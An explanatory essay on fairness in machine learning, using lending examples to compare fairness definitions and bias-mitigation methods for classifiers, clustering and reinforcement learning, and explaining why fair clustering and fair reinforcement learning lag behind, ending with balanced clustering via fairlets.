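# Fairness and bias mitigation in unsupervised learning and reinforcement learning, and why the methods lag behind supervised learning

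## What fairness means for a classifier, and how clustering and reinforcement learning differ

Fairness in machine learning is the study of automated decisions that treat some people or groups worse than others without good reason, and of ways to measure and reduce the difference. Its standard cases are loans, jobs, bail and medical care, where a model trained on past records can repeat old prejudices in decisions about new people. Researchers developed most of the field's definitions and methods for models that predict a known label, such as whether a borrower repaid, and later adapted them to models that look for structure in unlabelled data and to agents that learn by acting. Many algorithms now exist for both of these settings, but there is little evidence that they reduce harm to people.

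### Three kinds of learning at one lender

Supervised learning trains a model on examples whose answers are known. A lender, for instance, has records of past borrowers, each with some features (income, debts, years in the same job) and a label, repaid or defaulted. A training algorithm fits a model that predicts the label from the features, and the lender runs the model on new applicants. A model that predicts a category is a classifier, and one that predicts a number, such as the expected loss on a loan, is a regressor. Many classifiers produce a score first, and the lender approves everyone above some threshold.

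Unsupervised learning uses features but no labels. Suppose the same lender wants to divide its customers into five segments and write a different offer for each. A clustering algorithm puts customers with similar features into the same group, or cluster. No record shows which segment is correct for a customer, so nobody can check the result as they could check a prediction of repayment.

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a lending rule by trial and error. It approves or rejects an applicant, receives a reward (say, the profit or loss on the loan) and adjusts its rule to earn more over time. The reward measures the result of the chosen action, but not whether the other action would have been better. So the agent has to explore, which here means making some loans it currently estimates will be unprofitable.

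### Fairness measured against a label

A protected attribute is a trait, such as sex or race, that should not put anyone at a disadvantage. It divides the data into groups. Even after it is deleted from the data, other features often reveal it, as a postcode can reveal race. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, trained classifiers without the attribute and found that this did not always remove the discrimination.

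Group fairness requires some statistic to be about equal across groups, and the choice of statistic makes a large difference. For example, a hypothetical lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups. We assume we know whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, although a real lender does not (the problem of selective labels).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
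| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would default | 40 | 60 |
| Approved, would repay | 50 | 25 |
| Approved, would default | 10 | 5 |

Demographic parity means equal approval rates. The lender approves 60 of 100 people in group A and 30 of 100 in group B, a gap of 30 percentage points. Equal opportunity means equal true positive rates, which are the approval rates among people who would repay. The lender approves 50 of the 60 people who would repay in group A (83%) and 25 of 40 in group B (62.5%), a gap of about 21 points. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, which are the approval rates among people who would default. The lender approves 10 of the 40 people who would default in group A (25%) and 5 of 60 in group B (8%).

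*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds, and raised two objections to demographic parity. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Demographic parity also rules out the perfect classifier whenever repayment rates differ. For example, a lender with perfect foresight would approve 60 people in group A and 40 in group B. Both objections seem right to the extent that the label is right. But a classifier that perfectly matches a biased label passes equalized odds with the bias intact, so Hardt and colleagues told users to choose reliable target variables. Demographic parity doesn't depend on the label, and in hiring or admissions the law may require something like it.

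Calibration requires scores to match actual outcome rates within each group. If a lender gives people a score of 0.8, about 80% of them should repay, whichever group they come from. The counterpart for a yes-or-no decision is predictive parity, which requires approved applicants from each group to repay at the same rate. The lender in the table meets this requirement exactly, since 50/60 and 25/30 are both 83%, but it fails equalized odds.

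We should expect that combination when base rates (the shares of each group that would repay) differ. If both groups had the same error rates, a larger share of the people approved in the group with fewer repayers would default, because defaulters made up more of its applicants. An approval, or a given score, would then mean a lower chance of repayment in that group, which violates calibration.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the point for yes-or-no decisions into one equation:

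$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

Here $p$ is the base rate, PPV is the share of approved applicants who repay, FPR is the false positive rate, and FNR is the share of repayers whom the lender rejects. For group A the right-hand side is 1.5 × 0.2 × 0.833 = 0.25, and for group B it is 0.667 × 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.083. If the groups have the same PPV but different $p$, no threshold can make both FPR and FNR match.

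Her case was a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the score satisfied predictive parity. Both were correct. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score with predictive parity had to have some imbalance in its error rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version of this result for scores. A score can be calibrated in each group and also have the same average across groups for actual positives, and likewise for actual negatives, only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Even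 satisfying these conditions approximately requires data close to one of those two cases. The theorem applies to scores from human judges as well as from algorithms.

Individual fairness is a requirement on how each person is treated, and the usual form is that similar people get similar treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, made this precise. Let $d(x,y)$ be a distance between two applicants, from 0 for people who are alike for the purposes of the loan to 1 for people who are wholly unlike, and let $M(x)$ be the probability with which the lender approves $x$. The lender is fair if, for every pair,

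$$|M(x)-M(y)| \le d(x,y).$$

Two applicants at distance 0.1 may have approval probabilities of 0.70 and 0.62, but not 0.70 and 0.50. Approving everyone with the same probability always satisfies this condition, so the lender looks for the most profitable rule that satisfies it, which is a linear program and easy to solve. Choosing $d$ is harder, because someone has to decide which differences between applicants are relevant. Dwork and colleagues imagined a regulator or a civil rights organisation publicly proposing $d$.

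The individual and group requirements can conflict. Dwork and colleagues proved that their individual requirement guarantees approximate demographic parity only if the two groups, taken as a whole, are close together under $d$. If they aren't, the lender can equalize approval rates only by treating some near-identical applicants differently according to their group. In *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) point out that the individual requirement can also fail, because treating similar people alike preserves past injustice if the features or the distance reflect it.

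### Where a method can intervene

Methods for making a classifier fairer change the data before training (pre-processing), the training itself (in-processing), or the finished model's outputs (post-processing).

Reweighting is a simple form of pre-processing. Kamiran and Calders illustrated it with ten job applicants, in which four of the five men and two of the five women had a positive outcome. If sex and outcome were independent, the expected share of successful women would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the records. The actual share is 20%, so each successful woman gets a weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. The same calculation gives 0.67 for unsuccessful women, 0.75 for successful men and 2 for the one unsuccessful man. After weighting, both sexes succeed at a rate of 60%, and any training algorithm that accepts weights can use the data. The classifier doesn't need an applicant's sex to make a prediction.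 But balanced training data do not guarantee balanced predictions, so Kamiran and Calders measured discrimination on unmodified test data.

In-processing changes what the training algorithm minimises. Ordinarily this is a loss $L$, the average prediction error. A lender can add a penalty and minimise

$$L + \lambda \cdot \text{gap},$$

where the gap is, for example, the difference between the groups' average scores and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.20 and a gap of 0.30, and another has a loss of 0.23 and a gap of 0.10. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the first model wins, by 0.23 to 0.24; at $\lambda = 0.5$ the second wins, by 0.28 to 0.35. A well-known method of this type is the Prejudice Remover, whose penalty, as de Bodt, Mulders and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in machine learning*, describe it, reduces the statistical dependence between predictions and the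 protected attribute. The drawback is that the lender has to be able to change the training procedure.

Group thresholds are the standard example of post-processing. The lender keeps its score but sets a separate cutoff for each group to equalize the desired statistic. Hardt and colleagues tested this on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute and an imagined lender who breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default. A single cutoff for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, but black applicants who would not have defaulted had a much harder time getting loans than their white or Asian counterparts. Cutoffs chosen for equal opportunity kept 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds reduces profit more than equal opportunity because the lender must classify every group as poorly as the group for which the score works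 worst. Because one cutoff per group may not equalize both rates, the lender may also have to approve people between two cutoffs at random, with a set probability. These calculations use one dataset and leave out any change in how people borrow.

### Clustering, where distance replaces the label

A clustering algorithm needs some other standard of success, and the most common one is distance. Let $C$ be the set of customers and $d(i,j)$ the distance between two points. The algorithm picks a set $S$ of at most $k$ centres and a rule $\phi$ that assigns each customer $j$ to a centre $\phi(j)$. Three objectives are standard:

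$$k\text{-center:}\quad \min_{S,\phi}\ \max_{j\in C} d(j,\phi(j))$$

$$k\text{-median:}\quad \min_{S,\phi}\ \sum_{j\in C} d(j,\phi(j))$$

$$k\text{-means:}\quad \min_{S,\phi}\ \sum_{j\in C} d(j,\phi(j))^2$$

K-center minimises the longest distance any customer has to travel, k-median the total distance, and k-means the total of the squared distances, which gives long distances more weight. Suppose four customers live at kilometre 1 of a road and a fifth at kilometre 11, and a lender has money for one branch. K-median puts the branch at kilometre 1, which leaves the fifth customer 10 kilometres away. K-means puts it at the average position, kilometre 3, and k-center puts it at the midpoint, kilometre 6, so that nobody travels more than 5 kilometres. Choosing an objective therefore involves choosing whose distance counts, even without a fairness constraint. With no further constraint, each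 customer goes to the nearest centre, but a fairness constraint may send some of them to one further away.

In the branch example, people care about the distance itself, but in market segmentation they don't. *Fair Clustering* (Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues, 2024) explains that a lower value of the clustering objective means shorter journeys in facility location, whereas in data analysis the objective is only a proxy for finding real structure. Different algorithms can return very different clusters from the same data, with no ground truth to settle which is correct. This matters for fairness because equal opportunity, equalized odds and calibration all refer to the true label, and without one a researcher cannot compute a true positive rate for a cluster. The researcher can still count how many members of each group land in each cluster, or compare the groups' average distances to their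 centres.

### Reinforcement learning, where decisions change the data

The standard model for a problem of this kind is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. The transition probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this chance is assumed to depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still affects what happens next. For the lender, the state might be an applicant's credit record, and the actions are to approve or reject. A repayment improves the record and a default worsens it.

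A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state; it may choose at random with set probabilities. The return is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards usually discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards. Suppose an applicant has almost no credit history, and a first small loan to her loses the lender 10 on average. With probability 0.7 she repays, her record improves, and next year the lender makes her a larger loan with an expected profit of 40. Otherwise the lender never deals with her again. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of approving is −10 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 40 = 15.2. Rejecting her is worth 0 if she goes elsewhere, so the lender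 should approve the first loan even though that loan alone loses money on average.

A bandit is the special case with only one state. Each action has its own average reward, which the agent learns by trying it, and no action affects what comes next. A simple method keeps a running average for each action and usually takes the one with the highest, but occasionally picks at random in case an early estimate was misleading by chance. In a contextual bandit, the agent also sees some features of each applicant before choosing, but its choice still has no effect on who applies next. A lender who treated the first loan above as a bandit problem would consider only the expected loss of 10 and reject the applicant.

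A classifier's designer can usually treat the table of applicants and repayments as fixed and check each proposed rule against it, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent's decisions affect what data it collects. de Bodt and colleagues give the example of rejected loan applicants, who are then under-represented in later repayment data. In a full Markov decision process, the agent's decisions also affect the people themselves. A group that gets few loans today has few chances to build a credit record, so its applicants next year may have lower scores than they would have had under another policy.

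## Why most fairness methods were built for classifiers and regressors

The imbalance is easiest to see in publication counts. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers 341 publications on reducing bias in classifiers. Only three to seven appeared each year between 2009 and 2016, followed by 20 in 2017 and 46 in 2018. The search ended in July 2022, so today's total must be higher. In-processing was the most popular approach, used in 212 publications, compared with 123 for pre-processing and 56 for post-processing (some publications used more than one).

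Hort and colleagues looked only for classification methods that use tabular data, so this number shows the size of that field but not its share of all fairness research. They set this limit because they thought most of the existing literature was there.

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) allows a rough comparison of fairness research across tasks. It covers 558 fairness articles from seven conferences and several workshops between 2014 and June 2021, which used 226 datasets, and sorts the work into 25 tasks. Classification was the most common "by far", while regression was "a less popular task", even though it also has labels. Clustering and anomaly detection have their own entries, but reinforcement learning does not. The closest entry is "dynamical fairness", which covers repeated decisions in a changing environment. Fabris and colleagues treat it as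 a complication that can arise in many tasks.

Fairness software follows the same pattern. Holistic AI's *Mitigation* page lists the 30 methods in the company's open-source toolkit, six of them for clustering. Its table has columns for classification, regression, clustering and recommender systems, but none for reinforcement learning. Two other well-known toolkits, AI Fairness 360 (from IBM) and Fairlearn (which began at Microsoft), concentrate on classification and regression. Toolkits matter because most practitioners will not implement a method from a paper. Ten of the 15 most cited works in Hort and colleagues' collection are implemented in a public fairness toolkit.

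### What surveys of the other fields report

Gajane, Saxena and colleagues wrote in *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that most fairness research concerned supervised learning. In *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Reuel and Ma still called the understanding of fairness in this area "nascent", and dated the field's start to a 2017 paper by Jabbari and colleagues. The 2026 survey by de Bodt and colleagues compares fairness across supervised, semi-supervised, unsupervised and self-supervised learning, but does not cover reinforcement learning.

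Even these descriptions may overstate the amount of work on discrimination, since "fair" often means something else in this literature. Gajane and colleagues separate societal fairness, which concerns traits such as race and sex, from the fair division of a resource. Their review of applications describes three projects on societal fairness: choosing job applicants to interview, allocating vaccines, and recognising faces of different races. It lists many more on resource division, in areas including wireless networks, video streaming and road traffic.

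The coefficient of variation, which Reuel and Ma describe, shows what fairness means in that second group. It is the standard deviation of what the agents receive, divided by the average. If three video players get 2, 4 and 6 megabits per second, the standard deviation is 2 and the average is 4, so the coefficient is 0.5. If each gets 4, it is 0. Lowering the coefficient is a sensible way to share bandwidth, but the measure contains no protected attribute, so lowering it doesn't show whether a lender treats women worse than men.

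Adouani, Annane and Chelly Dagdia (2026) found in the survey *Rethinking fairness in unsupervised healthcare AI* that fairness had been studied extensively in supervised learning but was "insufficiently examined" in unsupervised learning, particularly in healthcare. Ali Vakilian, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, describes the research on fair clustering as "vast and growing" in the survey *Fair Clustering: Concepts, Methods, and Algorithms*. Both descriptions can be true because there are many fair clustering algorithms with proofs about their solution quality and running time, but not much work on what happens when a hospital uses one.

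Fairness methods for classifiers are ahead partly because they are older. The oldest in Hort and colleagues' collection date from 2009, whereas Vakilian credits a 2017 paper by Chierichetti and colleagues with pioneering the algorithmic study of fair clustering. But this head start doesn't explain why researchers started with classifiers. Five plausible reasons are labels, the closeness of a classifier's output to a decision, the ease of testing on a fixed dataset, law and public scandal, and shared benchmarks. Labels and closeness to a decision best explain the lag in clustering, and the need for more than a fixed dataset best explains the lag in reinforcement learning, while discrimination law explains neither lag.

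### A label makes errors countable

A researcher who has labels can count the mistakes a classifier makes in each group. Two researchers with the same predictions and labels will compute the same gap in true positive rates between groups. They may disagree about whether this is the right gap to care about, and Chouldechova's equation shows that they often can't close every gap at once, but they can measure the conflict.

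Clustering has no true labels, so researchers variously equalize the make-up of the clusters, the make-up of the chosen centres, or the groups' average distances. Vakilian notes that group fairness in clustering has no single canonical definition. Results in different papers are therefore hard to compare, and an improvement under one definition may not count as progress to someone who prefers another. This seems to be a large part of why clustering lags behind supervised learning.

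It explains less about reinforcement learning. An agent does receive a reward, so a researcher can compare the average reward from each group. But the researcher can't see what would have resulted from an action the agent didn't take. That is a serious problem, but lenders who train classifiers on past loans have it too.

The objection to this explanation is that a label can be biased, and errors counted against a biased label are the wrong ones to count. For example, the label in the dataset for COMPAS, a criminal risk score, is supposed to record whether a defendant reoffended. Fabris and colleagues point out that it actually records whether police arrested the defendant again, which depends on where police patrol and whom they stop.

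Suppose that 40 people in each of two groups reoffend, but police patrol group A's neighbourhoods more heavily and so catch more of its offenders. A model trained on arrests then rates some people as high-risk. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 40 | 40 |
| Reoffend, and police arrest them | 30 | 20 |
| Of those arrested, rated high-risk | 24 | 16 |
| Of those not arrested, rated high-risk | 2 | 4 |

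A researcher who has only the arrest records calculates a true positive rate of 24/30 = 80% for group A and 16/20 = 80% for group B, and reports that the model satisfies equal opportunity. But among everyone who actually reoffended, the model rated 26 of 40 people in group A as high-risk (65%) and 20 of 40 in group B (50%). Collecting more arrest records wouldn't reveal this gap.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known case of the same problem in an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's future medical costs and used them as a measure of need. But less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so at any given score the Black patients were sicker. Because the algorithm predicted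 costs well for both groups, checking its prediction errors would have found little wrong.

Labels therefore make fairness easier to measure in supervised learning, but this doesn't mean anyone has achieved it. Clustering lags behind supervised learning, but even there researchers sometimes measure the wrong thing.

### A classifier's output is often the decision

When a lender's classifier puts an applicant below the threshold, the applicant doesn't get the loan, so it is obvious who has lost out and what a fairer outcome would be. Assigning the same person to a customer segment with a clustering algorithm has no immediate effect on them. Whether they end up worse off depends on what the lender sends to that segment, and a marketing department that has no contact with the algorithm's designer may decide that.

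Fair labeled clustering, a variant of the clustering problem that Vakilian describes, illustrates this difference. Each cluster has a label, which here means a consequence such as a discount, not a correct answer. The fairness constraint applies across everyone who gets the same consequence, and individual clusters can have any make-up. Suppose the lender gives a discount to two of its segments, one with 80 people from group A and 20 from group B, and the other with 20 from group A and 80 from group B. Neither segment is balanced, but 100 people from each group get the discount.

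This is a form of demographic parity in which outcomes are assigned by cluster. It is also easier to solve than a version that requires balance inside every cluster. If each cluster's consequence is set in advance, an algorithm can find the best solution in polynomial time for any fixed number of consequences. Requiring balance inside every cluster makes the problem NP-hard, so no efficient exact algorithm is known and there probably isn't one. Knowing what the clusters are for can therefore simplify both the ethics and the mathematics, but designers of general-purpose clustering software usually don't know how the clusters will be used.

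The argument holds for segmentation and exploratory analysis but not for facility location. When a lender uses clustering to place its branches, the output is as much a decision about people as a loan decision is.

The explanation also fails for reinforcement learning, where the output is an action. A lending agent approves or rejects people just as a classifier does, so if closeness to decisions mattered most, reinforcement learning should have attracted fairness researchers early. Reuel and Ma similarly argue that fairness is especially relevant there because agents often affect people over a long period. One possible reply is that few agents were making decisions about people when the field was young. The many network applications in the survey by Gajane and colleagues are consistent with that reply, but they can't settle the matter because the survey covers only published projects.

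### One fixed table of data is enough to publish

A researcher with a new fair classifier can download a dataset, hold back part of it for testing, run the new method and several old ones, and report accuracy and a fairness gap for each. This may take a few days, and anybody can repeat it.

Researchers can also test fair clustering methods with only a fixed dataset. They run the algorithm on a downloaded table and report the value of the clustering objective and the balance of the clusters. Ease of testing therefore can't explain why fairness methods for clustering lag behind those for supervised learning.

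The difficulty of testing a new policy on existing records explains much of the lag in reinforcement learning. A new policy makes different decisions from the old one, and those decisions lead to situations that the old records may not contain. Researchers therefore need a simulator, a live trial or a statistical estimate to test the policy, and have to defend the assumptions behind whichever they choose. The datasets that Fabris and colleagues list as most used for dynamical fairness reflect this: a set of credit scores, COMPAS, and ML Fairness Gym, a collection of simulations.

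Old records are sometimes good enough if the problem is simple. Gajane and colleagues describe a study by Li and colleagues of 88,666 job applications to a Fortune 500 company. Li and colleagues treated the choice of whom to interview as a contextual bandit problem, so that the algorithm would deliberately select some applicants from backgrounds it had little data on. Compared with the company's own choices, this more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected, and the selected applicants were also more likely to be hired. Supervised models also improved hiring rates, but they picked far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. These results are encouraging, but a company only finds out whether someone gets hired if it interviews them, so the outcomes for everyone else must be estimated. A bandit also leaves out any effect of today's interviews on who applies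 next year, and a fixed dataset would be least useful for studying that effect.

Fixed data also have limits for classifiers. Gajane and colleagues cite work showing that a fairness constraint that looks good for a single decision can harm the group it was supposed to help once people respond to the decisions. COMPAS has a more basic gap. Fabris and colleagues mention that the dataset doesn't clearly record whether each defendant was detained or released before trial. Without that, it is hard to work out what would have happened under a different score. A downloaded table is enough to get a classification paper published, but it often isn't enough to show that the method would help anyone.

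### Law and public scandal

Hort and colleagues motivate research on classifiers partly by discrimination laws, such as the US Fair Housing Act and Equal Credit Opportunity Act. These laws would presumably apply to a lender that rejected applicants because of their race whether it used a classifier, a set of clusters or a reinforcement-learning agent. Reuel and Ma write that developers of reinforcement-learning agents have a legal duty to make sure that the agents don't discriminate on protected attributes. The law therefore gives companies a reason to want fair agents too, and can't by itself explain why fairness methods for unsupervised and reinforcement learning lag behind. At most it mattered indirectly, because companies tended to use scores to make the decisions it covers.

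Scandal may better explain the focus on classifiers and regressors. ProPublica published its analysis of COMPAS in 2016, and the number of publications on fair classifiers rose from 20 to 46 between 2017 and 2018. No comparable case exists for clustering. Vakilian thinks compelling case studies could draw attention to fair clustering, as ProPublica's did to fair classification.

The timing doesn't prove much, though. Hardt and colleagues also published equal opportunity in 2016, and a conference dedicated to fairness, now called FAccT, began in 2018. Machine learning was also growing quickly. Most importantly, researchers were already working on classifiers before the scandal. Kamiran and Calders published their reweighting method in 2011, and Dwork and colleagues presented individual fairness the same year. I think COMPAS made an existing line of work much bigger but had little to do with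 starting it. That would make scandal a modest factor in both lags, since neither clustering nor reinforcement learning got the same boost.

### Shared benchmarks keep people on the same task

Three datasets dominate the articles that Fabris and colleagues surveyed. Over 100 of the 226 datasets appear in just one article each.

| Dataset | Articles | Date of data | What the label records | A known problem |
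|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 118 | 1994 | Whether a person earned over $50,000 | Accuracy and fairness results are very sensitive to the $50,000 cutoff |
| COMPAS | 81 | 2013–2016 | Whether a defendant was arrested again within two years | Arrests are a biased measure of offending |
| German Credit | 35 | 1973–1975 | Whether a borrower paid every instalment on time | Nobody can reliably recover the borrowers' sex |

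Fabris and colleagues think these datasets became standard because early and influential work used them. A researcher with a new method then had good reason to test it on the same data, since reviewers knew the data and earlier results were available for comparison. Each new paper made the datasets a more natural choice for the next. Using Adult also let researchers show that they hadn't made up a dataset to suit their algorithm.

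Many papers used sex as the protected attribute in the German Credit dataset without checking how the data recorded it. The dataset combines sex and marital status in a single variable. The original documentation suggested that each value belonged to one sex only, and these papers extracted sex from the variable on that basis. However, one value covers both single men and women who are married, separated or divorced. A corrected version came out in 2019, but researchers continued to use the original coding for years. Papers that used the wrong coding reported gaps between "men" and "women" that were actually between two mixed groups.

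Benchmarks better explain why classification stayed ahead than how it got ahead, since researchers have to choose a task before it can have a standard dataset. Fair clustering reused the classification benchmarks. Its most used dataset is also Adult, followed by Bank Marketing and a set of hospital records of patients with diabetes. This made it easy to publish clustering algorithms, but researchers were testing them on data that nobody had collected for clustering people. Reinforcement learning couldn't reuse the benchmarks in the same way, because a dataset like Adult, a table of incomes from 1994, contains no actions and doesn't record what happened to people afterwards.

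### The two fields are behind in different ways

Fair clustering doesn't obviously lag behind supervised learning in the number of algorithms. Fabris and colleagues searched mostly machine learning, data mining and fairness conferences, so their survey probably misses some of the clustering work from theoretical computer science conferences.

Fair clustering lacks evidence about its effects on people. In his discussion of balanced clusters, Vakilian poses three open questions: whether a better approximation factor is possible with several groups, whether there is a nearly linear-time algorithm for more general objectives, and whether some results for two groups extend to more than two. These are good theoretical questions, but a hospital could have answers to all three and still not know whether its patients would be better off with balanced clusters. Vakilian leaves empirical work out of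 the survey, and calls representative datasets and benchmarks "crucial" for turning theory into practice.

Meeting a fairness constraint in clustering may not be good in itself, either. Bayer and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fair Clustering: A Causal Perspective* that optimising a fairness measure that ignores causes can introduce direct discrimination, meaning that the protected attribute itself affects which cluster a person ends up in. This can happen because an algorithm may have to move some people to a different cluster based on their group to balance the clusters.

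The shortage is more general in reinforcement learning, where there are fewer methods aimed at discrimination, toolkits offer little or nothing, and a convincing test takes more resources. A new benchmark would help, but it would have to represent how people respond to decisions, which researchers understand much less well than how to compute a true positive rate.

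## Equal representation of groups in every cluster

Research on fair clustering began with the requirement that every cluster contain each group in roughly the same proportion as the whole dataset. If 40% of a lender's customers are women, about 40% of each customer segment should be women. *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets* (Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), first presented in 2017, took the idea from disparate impact. Under this American legal doctrine, a rule that doesn't mention race or sex can still be discriminatory if it affects groups very differently and the decision maker can't justify it.

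They also had a technical reason for balancing the clusters. Engineers often give a classifier each person's cluster number as a feature. If the clusters follow group lines, the classifier can use that number as a substitute for the protected attribute.

### Why withholding the protected attribute isn't enough

Clustering by distance tends to separate groups whose features differ. Suppose a lender clusters its customers by income and weekly working hours, and the women work part-time more often than the men. With two clusters, the algorithm may well produce one that is mostly women and one that is mostly men, even though it has no data on sex. A classifier can learn from its labels which features help to predict repayment, but a clustering algorithm has no labels, so it counts every feature in the table, relevant or not.

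*Fast and effective algorithms for fair clustering at scale* (Mantuano, Kammermann and Baumann, 2026) cites a similar problem in college admissions. When Lee and colleagues (2024) removed race from a decision support system, the top-ranked pool of applicants became less diverse but no stronger academically.

An algorithm therefore needs the protected attribute to keep the groups mixed. This complicates the legal argument, because Chierichetti and colleagues describe the disparate impact doctrine as also prohibiting decisions that explicitly use race or sex.

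### Balance, and limits on each group's share

For two groups, red and blue, the balance of a cluster $C$ is

$$\text{balance}(C)=\min\left(\frac{\text{red}}{\text{blue}},\ \frac{\text{blue}}{\text{red}}\right).$$

A cluster of 30 red and 60 blue points has a balance of 0.5. The balance of a whole clustering is that of its least balanced cluster, and it can't be higher than the balance of the dataset. With 40 women and 60 men, for example, it can be at most 0.67.

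With more than two groups, Mantuano and colleagues use the smallest ratio between any two of them, so a cluster that is 50% white, 30% Black and 20% Asian has a balance of 0.4. Bera, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Algorithms for Clustering*, instead set a lower limit $\beta_i$ and an upper limit $\alpha_i$ on the share of each group $G_i$ in every cluster:

$$\beta_i \le \frac{|C\cap G_i|}{|C|} \le \alpha_i.$$

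The lower limit keeps a minority from being nearly absent from a cluster, and the upper limit stops any group from dominating it. In most of the tests, the limits were 0.8 times the group's overall share and that share divided by 0.8. If women are 33% of the dataset, they must make up between 26% and 41% of each cluster. Groups may overlap, so an older Black woman can count towards the limits for age, race and sex at once.

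Some applications need only an upper limit on each group's share of a cluster. *Exact ratio preservation via outliers for fair k-center clustering* (Arutyunova, Fast and colleagues, 2026) describes one in online advertising, where the points are keywords, the groups are advertisers, and no advertiser should dominate a cluster.

### The price of fairness on a line

Two red points lie at 0 and 1 on a line, two blue points lie at 10 and 11, and an algorithm chooses two of the four points as centres. If it ignores colour, the best clusters are {0, 1} and {10, 11}. In each cluster, one point is the centre and the other is 1 away, so the k-center objective is 1 and the k-median objective is 2. Both clusters have a balance of 0 because each contains only one colour.

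A balance of 1 requires equal numbers of red and blue points in each cluster. The clusters {0, 10} and {1, 11} meet this requirement, with a k-center cost of 10 and a k-median cost of 20. No other balanced clustering is cheaper. The price of fairness is the cost of the best fair solution divided by the cost of the best solution without the constraint, which is 10 for both objectives. (Chierichetti and colleagues divide the other way round, which gives 0.1.)

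A single cluster of all four points, centred at 1, also has objective values of 10 and 20. So when the clusters must be balanced, using two is no better than using one.

The price depends on where the groups are. If the points at 1 and 10 swap colours, the clusters {0, 1} and {10, 11} are already balanced and the price is 1. Mantuano and colleagues generated two sets of 21 points, each with three groups of seven, and required every cluster to contain equal numbers from each group. In one set, all the groups came from the same distribution, and in the other each group had its own. Dividing their best fair k-means cost by the ordinary k-means cost gives these prices:

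| Number of clusters | Same distribution | Different distributions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 3.29 |
| 4 | 1.16 | 4.27 |
| 5 | 1.42 | 5.82 |

When the groups' distributions differed, going from two clusters to five reduced the objective value by three quarters for ordinary clustering but by only a tenth for fair clustering. Requiring balance therefore worsens the clustering most where ordinary clustering would separate the groups most sharply.

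### How fairlets work

Chierichetti and colleagues turned fair clustering into ordinary clustering by first dividing the data into fairlets, which are very small sets that already satisfy the requirement. If there are as many red points as blue ones and the target balance is 1, a fairlet is one point of each colour. For k-center, the method has three steps:

1. Pair every red point with a blue one so that the longest distance within a pair is as short as possible. To do this, the algorithm picks a limit, connects all red and blue points that are no further apart than the limit, and checks whether these connections can give every point its own partner. A binary search finds the smallest limit that works.
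2. Pick one point from each fairlet as its centre, and cluster these centres with an ordinary algorithm that ignores colour. A standard choice is Gonzalez's method, which starts from any point and repeatedly adds the point furthest from the centres chosen so far.
3. Put both members of each fairlet in the cluster of their fairlet's centre.

Each cluster is balanced because it is a union of balanced sets. On the line above, the smallest workable limit is 10 and the fairlets are {0, 10} and {1, 11}. With $k=2$, each fairlet becomes a cluster, which is the best balanced solution. For k-median, the first step minimises the total distance within pairs instead of the longest distance.

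Suppose there are 40 red points and 60 blue ones, and the user accepts a balance of 0.5. Each fairlet then has one point of one colour and one or two of the other. For example, 20 pairs and 20 trios, each trio with two blue points, would use all 100. To find good fairlets, the algorithm solves a minimum-cost flow problem, which involves sending units through a network at the lowest total cost. Here the units represent links between red and blue points. Every point must have one or two links, each link adds 1 to the total cost, and links longer than the current limit are forbidden. The best solution never links two points that both have another link, since removing the link between them would lower the total by 1 and still leave every point linked. The links therefore form small stars, each with one point in the middle, and each star is a fairlet.

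### Why the cost stays within a constant factor

An algorithm is a 3-approximation if its cost is never more than three times the lowest possible. Let OPT be the k-center cost of the best balanced clustering. For a point $x$ whose fairlet has centre $y$ and ends up in a cluster with centre $c$, the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route) gives

$$d(x,c)\le d(x,y)+d(y,c).$$

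The second distance, $d(y,c)$, comes from ordinary clustering, and Gonzalez's method keeps it within 2·OPT. The bound on the first distance, $d(x,y)$, assumes equal numbers of red and blue points. Each cluster in the best balanced clustering then has as many red points as blue ones, so each red point can be paired with a blue point in the same cluster. Both points in a pair are within OPT of their cluster's centre, so the algorithm can keep $d(x,y)$ within OPT if it can use any point in the dataset as a fairlet's centre. The total is at most 3·OPT.

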